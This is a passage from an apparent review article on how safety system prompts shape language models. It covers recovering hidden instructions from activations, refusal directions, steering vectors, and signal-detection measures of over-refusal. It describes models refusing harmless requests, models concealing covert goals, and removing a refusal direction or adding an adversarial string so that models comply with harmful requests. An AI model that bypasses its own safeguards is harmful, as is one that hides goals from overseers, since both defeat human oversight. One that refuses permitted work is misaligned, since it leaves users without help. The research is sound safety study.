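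Some evidence suggests that reasoning does this. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. The network predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time using activations from before the agent reasoned, and 66 per cent using those from afterwards. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the earlier activations, although its accuracy for five moves was only 7 per cent (chance would give 0.1 per cent). After reasoning, the agent gave its chosen move a probability close to 1. The agent seems to start with a rough plan and use the reasoning to settle the next step.

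T. M. Scanlon's account of desire fits this behaviour better than the action-based theory. Scanlon holds that a person desires something if the thought of it keeps coming back in a favourable light and directs attention to reasons for pursuing it. A model that keeps returning to its instruction and searching for ways to satisfy it comes close to this description, at least in its outward behaviour.

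A defender of the first view can answer that reasoning simply adds text, and that text about privacy makes the concept of privacy more active. This is probably true when the model copies out a rule ten times. It is less convincing for a sentence such as "Strangers can open this folder, so the drafts are exposed", which connects the rule to a fact that wasn't in the prompt. But reasoning can also work against the instruction. The model may never mention the rule in its reasoning, or may wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't apply, and each later step will then build on the mistake.

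### Recovering instructions from activations

If an instruction guides a model throughout its work, the model's activations should contain traces of it while the model writes. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) trains an interpreter to find such traces and turn them into a list of instructions in plain language. The model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, first answers a prompt. The interpreter then receives the layer 16 activations for the last 128 tokens of the answer, but never the prompt or the activations for the prompt's tokens. A learned conversion turns the 128 activations into inputs for a second copy of the same model, with small trained additions, which writes the list.

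The interpreter first learned to reproduce reference lists for about 280,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for recovering instructions and penalised it for making them up, with another language model judging its lists. The final test used 1,000 prompts of kinds not used in training. PRISM recovered 74.5 per cent of the instructions on average, and 1.4 per cent of the items it listed had no basis.

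| Type of prompt | Instructions recovered by PRISM | Recovered by GPT-5.5 from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single tasks | 97% | 92% |
| Role, style and format rules | 74% | 44% |
| A covert goal the model must conceal | 60% | 46% |
| An instruction planted in a document or tool result | 67% | 54% |

The figures for covert goals and planted instructions include the harmless instructions in the same prompts. When only the covert goals are counted, PRISM found 83 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 found 56 per cent. The activations therefore seem to contain information about instructions that the written answer doesn't reveal. Part of the gap may instead be due to training, since PRISM was trained extensively on this exact task and GPT-5.5 wasn't trained on it at all.

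This shows a little more than that the model read its instructions. The activations come from the end of the answer, so information about the instructions was still available long after the model had processed the prompt. But the scoring compares PRISM's list with the instructions in the prompt, whether or not the model followed them. If the model had read "never mention prices" and then ignored it, listing that rule would still raise PRISM's score.

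Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the underlying problem using a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers can train a classifier to work out the board position from the model's activations. In principle, though, the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the classifier might have learned the rules and worked out the position itself. To rule this out, researchers have to change the supposed representation and see whether the model's moves change to match. The worry is greater with PRISM because it is far more powerful than a simple classifier. Usama and Chang's results are another reason for caution, since a prompt can be easy to detect in the activations without changing them much.

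PRISM sometimes lists rules, such as "be polite", that the model was clearly following but that appear nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't have read them there. However, the interpreter may have inferred these rules from the content of the answer, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may be too lenient towards such plausible guesses. A better test would compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that obeys an instruction and one that breaks it. If PRISM lists the instruction equally often for both, it is detecting what the model read. If it lists the instruction mainly when the model obeys, it may be detecting what guides the model.

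### From a learned concept to a goal

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd argues that developers should let a system learn about the world first and then select one of its concepts as its goal. Developers usually reward good behaviour instead and hope that the right goal forms. Herd compares the task to teaching an alien what kindness is. Examples of kind acts might leave it with the wrong idea, but if we could read its thoughts, we could say "that!" when it was thinking of kindness. In one version of the proposal, developers state the goal in ordinary language to an agent built on a language model, much as they would in a safety prompt.

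A reader replied that a concept alone doesn't motivate anything. For example, a child named Johnny knows that hitting his friends is bad because his mother told him so, but he cares only because he is attached to her. Herd answered that telling a child is merely "goal suggestion". In the version for systems with a separate component that evaluates outcomes, developers would edit the weights to connect the chosen concept directly to that component, as if rewiring Johnny's brain to make hitting feel bad. Herd also denies that steering vectors really select goals, because a language model has no such component.

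By that standard, a safety prompt only suggests a goal, since it changes no weights. But another reader pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, may select goals from what a model has already learned, and Herd agreed. This supports the second view, because post-training could give a model what Johnny gets from his attachment to his mother, a general readiness to take instructions seriously. The prompt would then only have to supply the instruction. Herd thinks language models have goals only in a weak, implicit sense, but he expects stronger ones in agents with added memory and a component that keeps them on task.

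### A character with a goal

Both views are correct on a middle position, in which the network infers from its context which character is speaking, and that character has the goal of following its instructions. Marks and colleagues, who call their version of this idea the persona selection model, illustrate it with a story that a base model continued. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network had to represent David's goal and find a way for him to pursue it, but that doesn't mean the network wanted the job.

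The equation from the previous section, Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x), combines the two descriptions if c stands for a character. The first view describes p(c|x), the weight the prompt gives to each character, and the second describes p(y|c), the text a given character would produce. If the character is a careful assistant, the most probable text may well include plans, second attempts and checks against the instruction.

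This position also answers an objection to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour completely, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own desires. An instance that plays chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry, even if the same network wrote poems the day before. They don't regard the evidence as decisive.

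For a developer, this means that a goal can be real but fragile. While the model is playing the careful assistant, that character may pursue "Never expose private data" with great ingenuity. If other text leads the model to play a different character, the goal disappears along with the assistant, even though nobody has given a reason to abandon it.

The middle position risks explaining every outcome. If a model follows its instruction, proponents can say the character had the goal, and if it doesn't, they can say another character took over. To make the position testable, they have to predict which character a context will select and what that character would do. They also have to specify whether the network has any aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a network that runs the character like an operating system, with no aims of its own, to an alien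 mind that plays the character for its own purposes.

In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task about the probability of a dice roll, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and with "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 such pairs, it systematically gave the outcome it preferred a higher probability, while its base model usually gave both about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that belonged to the user. This doesn't prove that the network has goals, but it is some evidence against the idea that they stay inside one character.

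### Telling the views apart

Researchers could still distinguish a goal from an active concept of refusal, most simply by finding a case in which refusing does harm. Suppose a user writes that they have already mixed bleach and ammonia in a small bathroom and feel dizzy. A system with the goal of preventing harm will tell them to get out at once. If the instruction has only made the concept of refusal more active, the system is more likely to refuse, because the message contains the same dangerous words as a request for the recipe. Psychologists use a similar test to tell goals from habits in animals. They make a reward worthless and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

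A defender of the first view could say that "careful assistant" is also a learned concept, and that careful assistants know what to do in an emergency. The test therefore needs a harm that the training text doesn't contain. A prompt could describe an imaginary factory where boxes with blue labels give off a poisonous gas when they are near boxes with green ones, and tell an agent to keep the workers safe while it plans deliveries. The experimenters would first check that the agent can reroute a delivery, relabel a box and warn a supervisor, then block these options one after another. If the agent kept finding unrelated ways to protect the workers, it would meet Bennett's condition of unity, and its behaviour would be hard to explain as a familiar pattern of refusal.

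Even then, a system playing a character with a goal would pass the test as easily as a system that has the goal itself. To learn what steers the model's choices, researchers would have to change the goal represented inside it, say from protecting the workers to protecting the boxes, and see whether all its later choices change too. Nobody has done this for a safety instruction. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar in their grid by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the target was in a different place. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced the activations at every layer at once, which is close to showing it a different grid or giving it a different answer.

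## Steering vectors and the refusal direction

Arghal and colleagues replaced all of a model's activations at once in their grid, which changes too much to show which part of them mattered. Steering is more selective because it moves the activations along a single concept direction. The best-known steering experiments concern refusal. Some of their results suggest that a safety prompt pushes the activations along a refusal direction and that the model refuses past some point, but other results don't fit this account.

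### Adding a direction and removing it

The two sets of texts behind a steering vector should differ mainly in one respect. With gloomy and cheerful film reviews, and activations recorded at the same layer, the vector is:

v = mean activation on gloomy reviews − mean activation on cheerful reviews

Whatever the two sets share, such as talk of actors and plots, largely cancels out. Dividing v by its length gives a direction d with a length of 1. While the model writes something new, researchers add a multiple of d to its activation h:

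h → h + m·d

A positive m should make the text gloomier and a negative m more cheerful.

Removing a direction is a different operation. The dot product h·d measures how far an activation lies along the direction, which we can call its score. Removal subtracts exactly that much:

h → h − (h·d)d

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and d is (1, 0). The activation (3, 4) has a score of 3. Adding two steps turns it into (5, 4), and removal turns it into (0, 4). The same operations turn (−1, 4) into (1, 4) and (0, 4). Addition moves every activation by the same distance, so a gloomy text still scores higher than a cheerful one. Removal gives every text a score of zero, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

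### A single direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected one direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer and wrote harmful text instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse more often on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

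Removing the refusal direction did little damage to the models' other abilities, with scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics falling by less than 1 per cent on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, on which every model did worse. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

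Ordinary refusals in these models therefore depend heavily on one direction, but it is less clear what that direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, and they allow that it might represent "harm", "danger", or something we have no word for.

Text in the prompt can also act on this direction. In the smallest Qwen model, a string of nonsense placed after a harmful request made the model comply. The string lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction almost to the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This evidence comes from one string in one small model. A safety prompt might have the opposite effect and raise the similarity.

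### What removal should do to a safety prompt

Suppose safety prompts act only along this direction, and a model refuses any request that scores above 2 on it. A harmful request scores 4. If someone subtracts 3, the score falls to 1 and the model complies. Adding a safety prompt that adds 2 raises the score to 3, and the model refuses again. So far, the influences simply add up, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

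Removing the refusal direction, by contrast, sets the score to zero however much the request and the safety prompt contribute. Here they contribute 4 and 2, but the model complies with or without the prompt. If prompts act only along the refusal direction, a safety prompt should have no effect once that direction is removed.

Arditi and colleagues' results test this prediction, although they collected them for another purpose. They removed the refusal direction from models and then gave them 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with and without each model family's default system prompt. Llama 2's default is a safety prompt that tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal content. Qwen's is only "You are a helpful assistant."

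| Model with the refusal direction removed | Harmful requests fulfilled, no system prompt | Harmful requests fulfilled, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The prediction fails badly for Llama 2. In the largest model, the safety prompt prevented more than nine-tenths of the harmful answers even though the refusal direction was gone, so it must have worked some other way. Llama 2 may have another refusal mechanism that a system prompt activates. The researchers derived the direction from inputs without a system prompt, so they could easily have missed it. Alternatively, the prompt may have led the model to give harmless answers instead of refusing, since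 it also asks for responses that are "positive in nature". The success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from harmless answers.

The wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Two of the altered Qwen models still fulfilled 75.5 and 78.0 per cent of the requests when given Llama 2's safety prompt. Across 12 system prompt settings, including two with no text, the success rate averaged 30 per cent in the smallest Llama 2 model, with a standard deviation of 23 points. In the Qwen model of the same size, it averaged 77 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A developer who copies a safety prompt from one model to another can't assume it will have the same effect.

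In Llama 2, a safety prompt does more than increase activation along a single refusal direction. It may also activate other concepts, such as respect or honesty, which would be consistent with the view that prompts activate concepts.

### Several directions, one blunt effect

Later work found more directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation instead of comparing averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in positive amounts. Mixtures throughout these cones affected refusal, but less reliably as the number of dimensions grew.

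Perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one leaves the score on the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers combine information from many directions. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions and found that the other became weaker in later layers. This dependence is a further problem for Bigelow and colleagues' derivation. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for and found several directions that passed a stricter test, in which removing one had to leave the presence of the others almost unchanged throughout the network. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions had a larger effect, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms.

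Separate mechanisms of this kind could explain how Llama 2's safety prompt survived, although the study didn't include Llama 2. Optimisation may also find directions that work when researchers manipulate them but that the model never uses itself. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to construct text that weakened one of the independent directions, and it got the model to comply with 36 per cent of harmful requests. Text can therefore affect at least one of these directions, though an ordinary safety prompt may not.

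Having many directions doesn't necessarily give a developer finer control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that treat the model as human. The directions clearly differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

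The researchers then added each direction to three models and tested them on 100 requests that they should refuse and 100 that they should answer, chosen so that the unmodified models got half of each group right. At the strengths they report, almost every direction raised the refusal rate for both groups towards 100 per cent, so accuracy stayed near 50 per cent. The directions differed mostly in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human produced emphatic statements that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

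Steering is blunt because it shifts the score of every request. In the invented example, adding 2 also raises a harmless request from 1 to 3, past the threshold for refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that, at the same rate of over-refusal, their optimised direction led models to refuse more harmful requests than the averaged one did.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A model can refuse more often because its judgement of requests has changed or only because it is readier to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this distinction inside models by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which includes the chat template's closing markers.

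Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the full input, they clustered by whether the model would refuse, so a harmful request that the model answered resembled harmless ones. Subtracting one cluster's average activation from the other's gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

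Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so researchers can't distinguish the two by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

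On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the researchers' post about the work objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to bring out words that express refusal, which here include "No". This explanation weakens half of their test, because if the direction favours "No" in any case, a "No" about the cake can't show that the judgement is unchanged. In the slides for the paper, the refusal direction also produces "No" when the user wants to make a bomb, which supports this reading. The result for the harmfulness direction is much stronger, since a simple push towards refusing would not produce "Certainly".

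A safety prompt could change the model's assessment of a request, its readiness to refuse, or both. Removing the refusal direction might leave a changed assessment intact, but the model would then need another way to act on that assessment.

### Prompts against steering vectors

If a prompt only pushed activations along one direction, adding that direction to the activations directly should work about as well as writing the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on two Gemma 2 models. The models had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which gives the lowest rating the most weight.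 An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one with any zero scores zero.

Prompts clearly outscored vectors made by subtracting averages. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the original scores for 500 concepts at one layer of each model. Prompts scored 0.73 in the smaller model and 1.08 in the larger one, while the vectors scored 0.18 and 0.32.

Better methods have since narrowed the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, which acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, reached 0.87 and 1.12. Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. With better-chosen features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a new steering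 method that does worse than prompting on the *AxBench* tasks but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

How well steering works seems to depend on how specifically the behaviour is described. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompts on the coarsest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind as the descriptions became more specific, while prompts did about equally well at every level of detail. This counts in favour of safety prompts, which often have to draw fine distinctions. The instruction "Explain what a medicine does but don't recommend a dose" is easy to write but would be hard to express as a single direction.

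*Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple instruction with the best of six steering methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and found large differences between tasks. On tasks that favoured instructions, such as expressing anger or acting as a character that seeks wealth, instructions succeeded 90 per cent of the time and steering 40 per cent. Steering was better at making the model sound joyful, and far better at getting it to produce harmful content, which instructions almost never achieved.

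The last result arises because a model processes an instruction with everything it has learned, including its training to refuse certain instructions, whereas a steering vector bypasses some of that processing. A safety prompt instructs the model to behave in ways its training already favours, so the model shouldn't resist it in the same way.

Guardieiro and colleagues also tried increasing the model's attention to its instruction. Attention layers divide a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If an instruction gets 10 per cent of it, multiplying that share by five and rescaling all the shares to fit the total gives the instruction about 36 per cent. Boosting attention this way matched or beat both ordinary instructions and steering on every task except joy. Some instructions apparently fail because they get too little attention, even though the model is able to follow them.

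Another weakness of steering is that a vector that works on average may do nothing, or do harm, in a particular conversation. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that in many sets of questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the share was 29 to 43 per cent, depending on the wording of the texts used to make the vector. These figures count any shift in the relative probability of two answers, however small, so many of the shifts would not have changed the model's choice. The later study also found that vectors worked better when the differences between the paired texts pointed in similar directions, so researchers can partly predict which vectors will fail.

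The effect of steering also depends on the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews the 2024 work, notes that vectors had consistently smaller effects when researchers added instructions, whether these supported or opposed the behaviour. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, an added instruction should not change the vector's contribution.

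### The route a prompt takes

A direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations may play no part in how a prompt changes that behaviour. To find out how the prompt works, researchers have to measure how it changes the activations and then test whether those changes affect the behaviour.

Heyman and Vandeputte had a model write an answer under a prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the prompt and compared the activations token by token. Prompts that asked for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector, which adds the same amount at every token, imitates this effect poorly. At the layer where they added such a vector, the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering, although later layers partly closed the gap.

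Their improved method uses one direction per layer but calculates a separate strength for each token. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it reproduced the effect of a sycophancy prompt so well that, from the tenth layer on, it matched the prompt's activations more closely than other prompts asking for the same trait did. It did worse with formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections, and barely reproduced the effect of several of them. A single direction at each layer may therefore describe some prompts fairly well and others badly. The study didn't include safety prompts.

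Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested whether a prompt affects refusals by acting on the refusal direction. They studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, since a refusal can leave someone without support. Clinicians helped write a prompt instructing the models to acknowledge the person's distress, check on their immediate safety and direct them to help. The prompt reduced refusals and lowered the activations' scores on a refusal direction derived from unrelated harmful requests.

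The researchers measured the average size of this drop, then produced the same drop artificially in models without the guidance and reversed it in models with the guidance. The table gives Phi-4-mini's refusal rates on samples from three collections of posts. These samples contain an unusually high share of posts that the model had refused.

| Collection | No guidance | No guidance, drop added | Guidance | Guidance, drop reversed |
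|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 35.3% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 10.5% |
| Self-harm detection posts | 37.4% | 16.3% | 18.5% | 47.0% |
| Posts from X | 39.9% | 24.6% | 21.7% | 52.9% |

On the last two collections, the artificial drop reduced refusals about as much as the guidance did. On the Reddit posts it accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the reduction, but reversing the drop restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Random changes of the same size didn't have these effects. This suggests that in Phi-4-mini the prompt worked partly through the refusal direction.

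The results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were different. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals of the Reddit posts from 34 per cent to 0.3 per cent, so the direction could control them. Yet reversing the guided model's drop along that direction had no effect, and random changes reduced refusals about as much as the measured drop did. The guidance therefore seems to have relied on something else. It was a long clinical protocol meant to reduce refusals, so a short safety prompt meant to increase them could work through yet another mechanism.

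The guidance also improved the answers themselves. A language model with a 29-item checklist found at least one problem in 44.7 per cent of Phi-4-mini's unguided responses to the Reddit posts, but in only 2.9 per cent of the guided ones. When the researchers reversed the drop along the refusal direction, refusals increased, but the share of guided responses with problems rose only to 3.7 per cent. When they removed the refusal direction and gave no guidance, Phi-4-mini refused less often, but 71.4 per cent of its responses had problems.

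## What a safety prompt changes: judgement or readiness to refuse

The clinical guidance that Goel and colleagues tested changed how often a model refused and also improved its answers. Researchers can't tell from a count of refusals whether a safety prompt improves a model's judgement. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and then 90 of them once a developer adds "Never give harmful information". Its judgement may have improved, or it may only have become readier to refuse. To find out which, researchers have to test harmless requests as well.

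### Harmful and harmless questions move together

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tests both explanations on eight older chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The two sets had the same form and nearly the same length, so a difference in the models' activations between them probably reflected harm rather than style. The researchers asked every question without a system prompt and with each of three safety prompts, and sampled 20 answers each time.

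Zheng and colleagues took the top layer's activation at the last token of each input and plotted it using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the models refused more often, and didn't noticeably widen the gap between them. They concluded that the models could already recognise harmful questions and that the prompts made the models readier to refuse.

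The table gives the results for one of the three prompts, Llama 2's official one.

| Model | Harmful questions answered, no prompt | With safety prompt | Harmless questions refused, no prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| Code Llama | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| Orca 2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
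| Mistral 0.2 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenChat 3.5-1210 | 58% | 3% | 0% | 1% |

Llama 2 and Code Llama had gone through extensive safety training and already refused almost every harmful question, so the prompt mainly made them refuse about a fifth of the harmless ones. In the other models, it reduced answers to harmful questions much more than it increased refusals of harmless ones. Orca 2 went from answering 54 per cent of the harmful questions to answering 2 per cent, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only to 4 per cent, which suggests that it hadn't simply become readier to refuse.

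The plots may also understate what a prompt can do, because the questions were easy. Zheng and colleagues had dropped every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that models separate ordinary harmless requests from malicious ones internally, but that the harmless requests they wrongly refuse overlap with the malicious ones. Better judgement would be visible mainly on requests in that overlap, and most of Zheng and colleagues' questions probably lay outside it.

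### Separating judgement from readiness

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can separate better judgement from greater readiness to refuse. It treats a decision as a comparison between an uncertain score and a threshold. For refusals, the score is how harmful a request seems, and the model refuses any request that scores above the threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. Better judgement moves the groups' scores further apart, whereas greater readiness to refuse lowers the threshold, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

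Nobody can observe these scores directly, but two rates are enough to estimate the quantities that matter. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate FA is the share of harmless ones that it refuses. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then:

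d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two groups of requests. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means the model is readier to refuse. The formulas assume that both groups form bell curves of equal width.

The invented model from the start of this section refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests. If it also refuses 10 per cent of harmless ones, a safety prompt could raise its hit rate to 90 per cent in quite different ways:

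| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety prompt | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| After, if only readiness changes | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After, if only judgement changes | 90% | 4.3% | 3.00 | 0.22 |

Vicuna's results, reported by Zheng and colleagues, are a real example of the middle row. Its hit rate rose from 79 to 95 per cent and its false alarm rate from 1 to 8 per cent. With the usual small correction for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent, d' is about 3.0 before and after, while c falls from 0.69 to −0.11.

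For Orca 2, the same calculation gives a rise in d' from 2.5 to 3.7, but this may not reflect better judgement. The first figure depends on a false alarm rate of zero in 100 harmless questions. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the model would still usually refuse none of the 100, and d' before the prompt would have been about 3.6. A lower threshold for refusing could therefore explain nearly all of the change. When a model almost never refuses harmless questions, a test with 100 of them is too small to distinguish better judgement from a lower threshold.

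### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth used harder requests. Their harmless ones came from XSTest, which contains both safe requests that look sensitive and unsafe counterparts to them. They tested ten open models on 850 requests, 600 of them harmful, under 72 system prompts. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the order of authority among instructions, distrusting outside text, giving safe partial help, and treating harmful text as material to analyse.

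Each prompt family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt in the refusal family reads "Be safety-first when responding". The explicit version describes which requests to refuse, and the fullest version adds what to do when a case is unclear. A language model that saw only the answers labelled each one as a refusal or one of five other kinds of response.

The table shows the share of the variation in d' and c that each factor explains, leaving out variation explained by the other factors. This measure, partial eta squared, runs from 0 to 1.

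| Factor | Effect on discriminability, d' | Effect on criterion, c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

All 13 models were readier to refuse under the refusal prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.553. At a d' of 2.4, close to the study's average, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on who uses the product. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the change would prevent about 7 more harmful answers per 100,000 requests and refuse about 2,700 more harmless requests.

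Clearer prompts had a similar effect. The average c fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed ones, even though some of those warned against refusing harmless requests. Discriminability rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could easily be chance. A developer who spells out the rules should therefore expect more refusals, but can't count on the model getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

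The choice of model affected discriminability far more than any change of wording did. Among the ten open models, discriminability ranged from 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also did well, with d' between 2.88 and 4.08, but they answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. Only eight of the 28 requests that every model answered are harmful, so a different response to one of them changes the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to those 28, prompt family still had a larger effect on c than on d' (0.215 against 0.060). They also ran the frontier models at low reasoning effort, so if long reasoning helps a model apply its instructions, this test would largely have missed it.

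The main analysis leaves out the condition with no system prompt, so it can't show whether adding a safety prompt improves judgement. It also calculates d' from refusals alone, so a clarifying question in response to a harmful request counts as a failure to refuse. Prompts that asked the model to seek clarification raised the share of answers with a clarifying question from 32.3 to 47.4 per cent. The scoring rule alone could therefore explain why these prompts had a lower d' than answering prompts, 2.28 against 2.46.

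The labels for the subtler responses are also unreliable. One person checked 105 answers from the frontier models and agreed with the automated label on 68.6 per cent of them. Of the 27 answers the checker considered safe partial help, the automated system gave only 5 the same label. The study is therefore good evidence that the wording of a system prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses, but weaker evidence about whether a prompt can improve a model's judgement in ways that don't end in a refusal.

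### How far a prompt changes the activations

If a safety prompt only lowers the threshold for refusing, it might change little inside the model. Usama and Chang report something like this. They measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of activations by the pattern of similarities within each set. This is a bit like comparing two maps of the same country by the distances between towns. The maps still match perfectly if one is rotated or printed at twice the size.

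In the formula, X and Y hold the activations for the same tokens at one layer, without and with the system prompt. Each row is a token, and the average of every column has been set to zero. The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

A value of 1 means that the two patterns are the same, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Usama and Chang average the value over 100 questions and count a layer as changed if the average is below 0.95. The share of changed layers is the prompt's "penetration". These are the averages for the 14 smaller models:

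| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | a grumpy old man | 50.3% |
| Format | bullet points only | 44.5% |
| Subject area | a constitutional lawyer | 26.2% |
| Safety | refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

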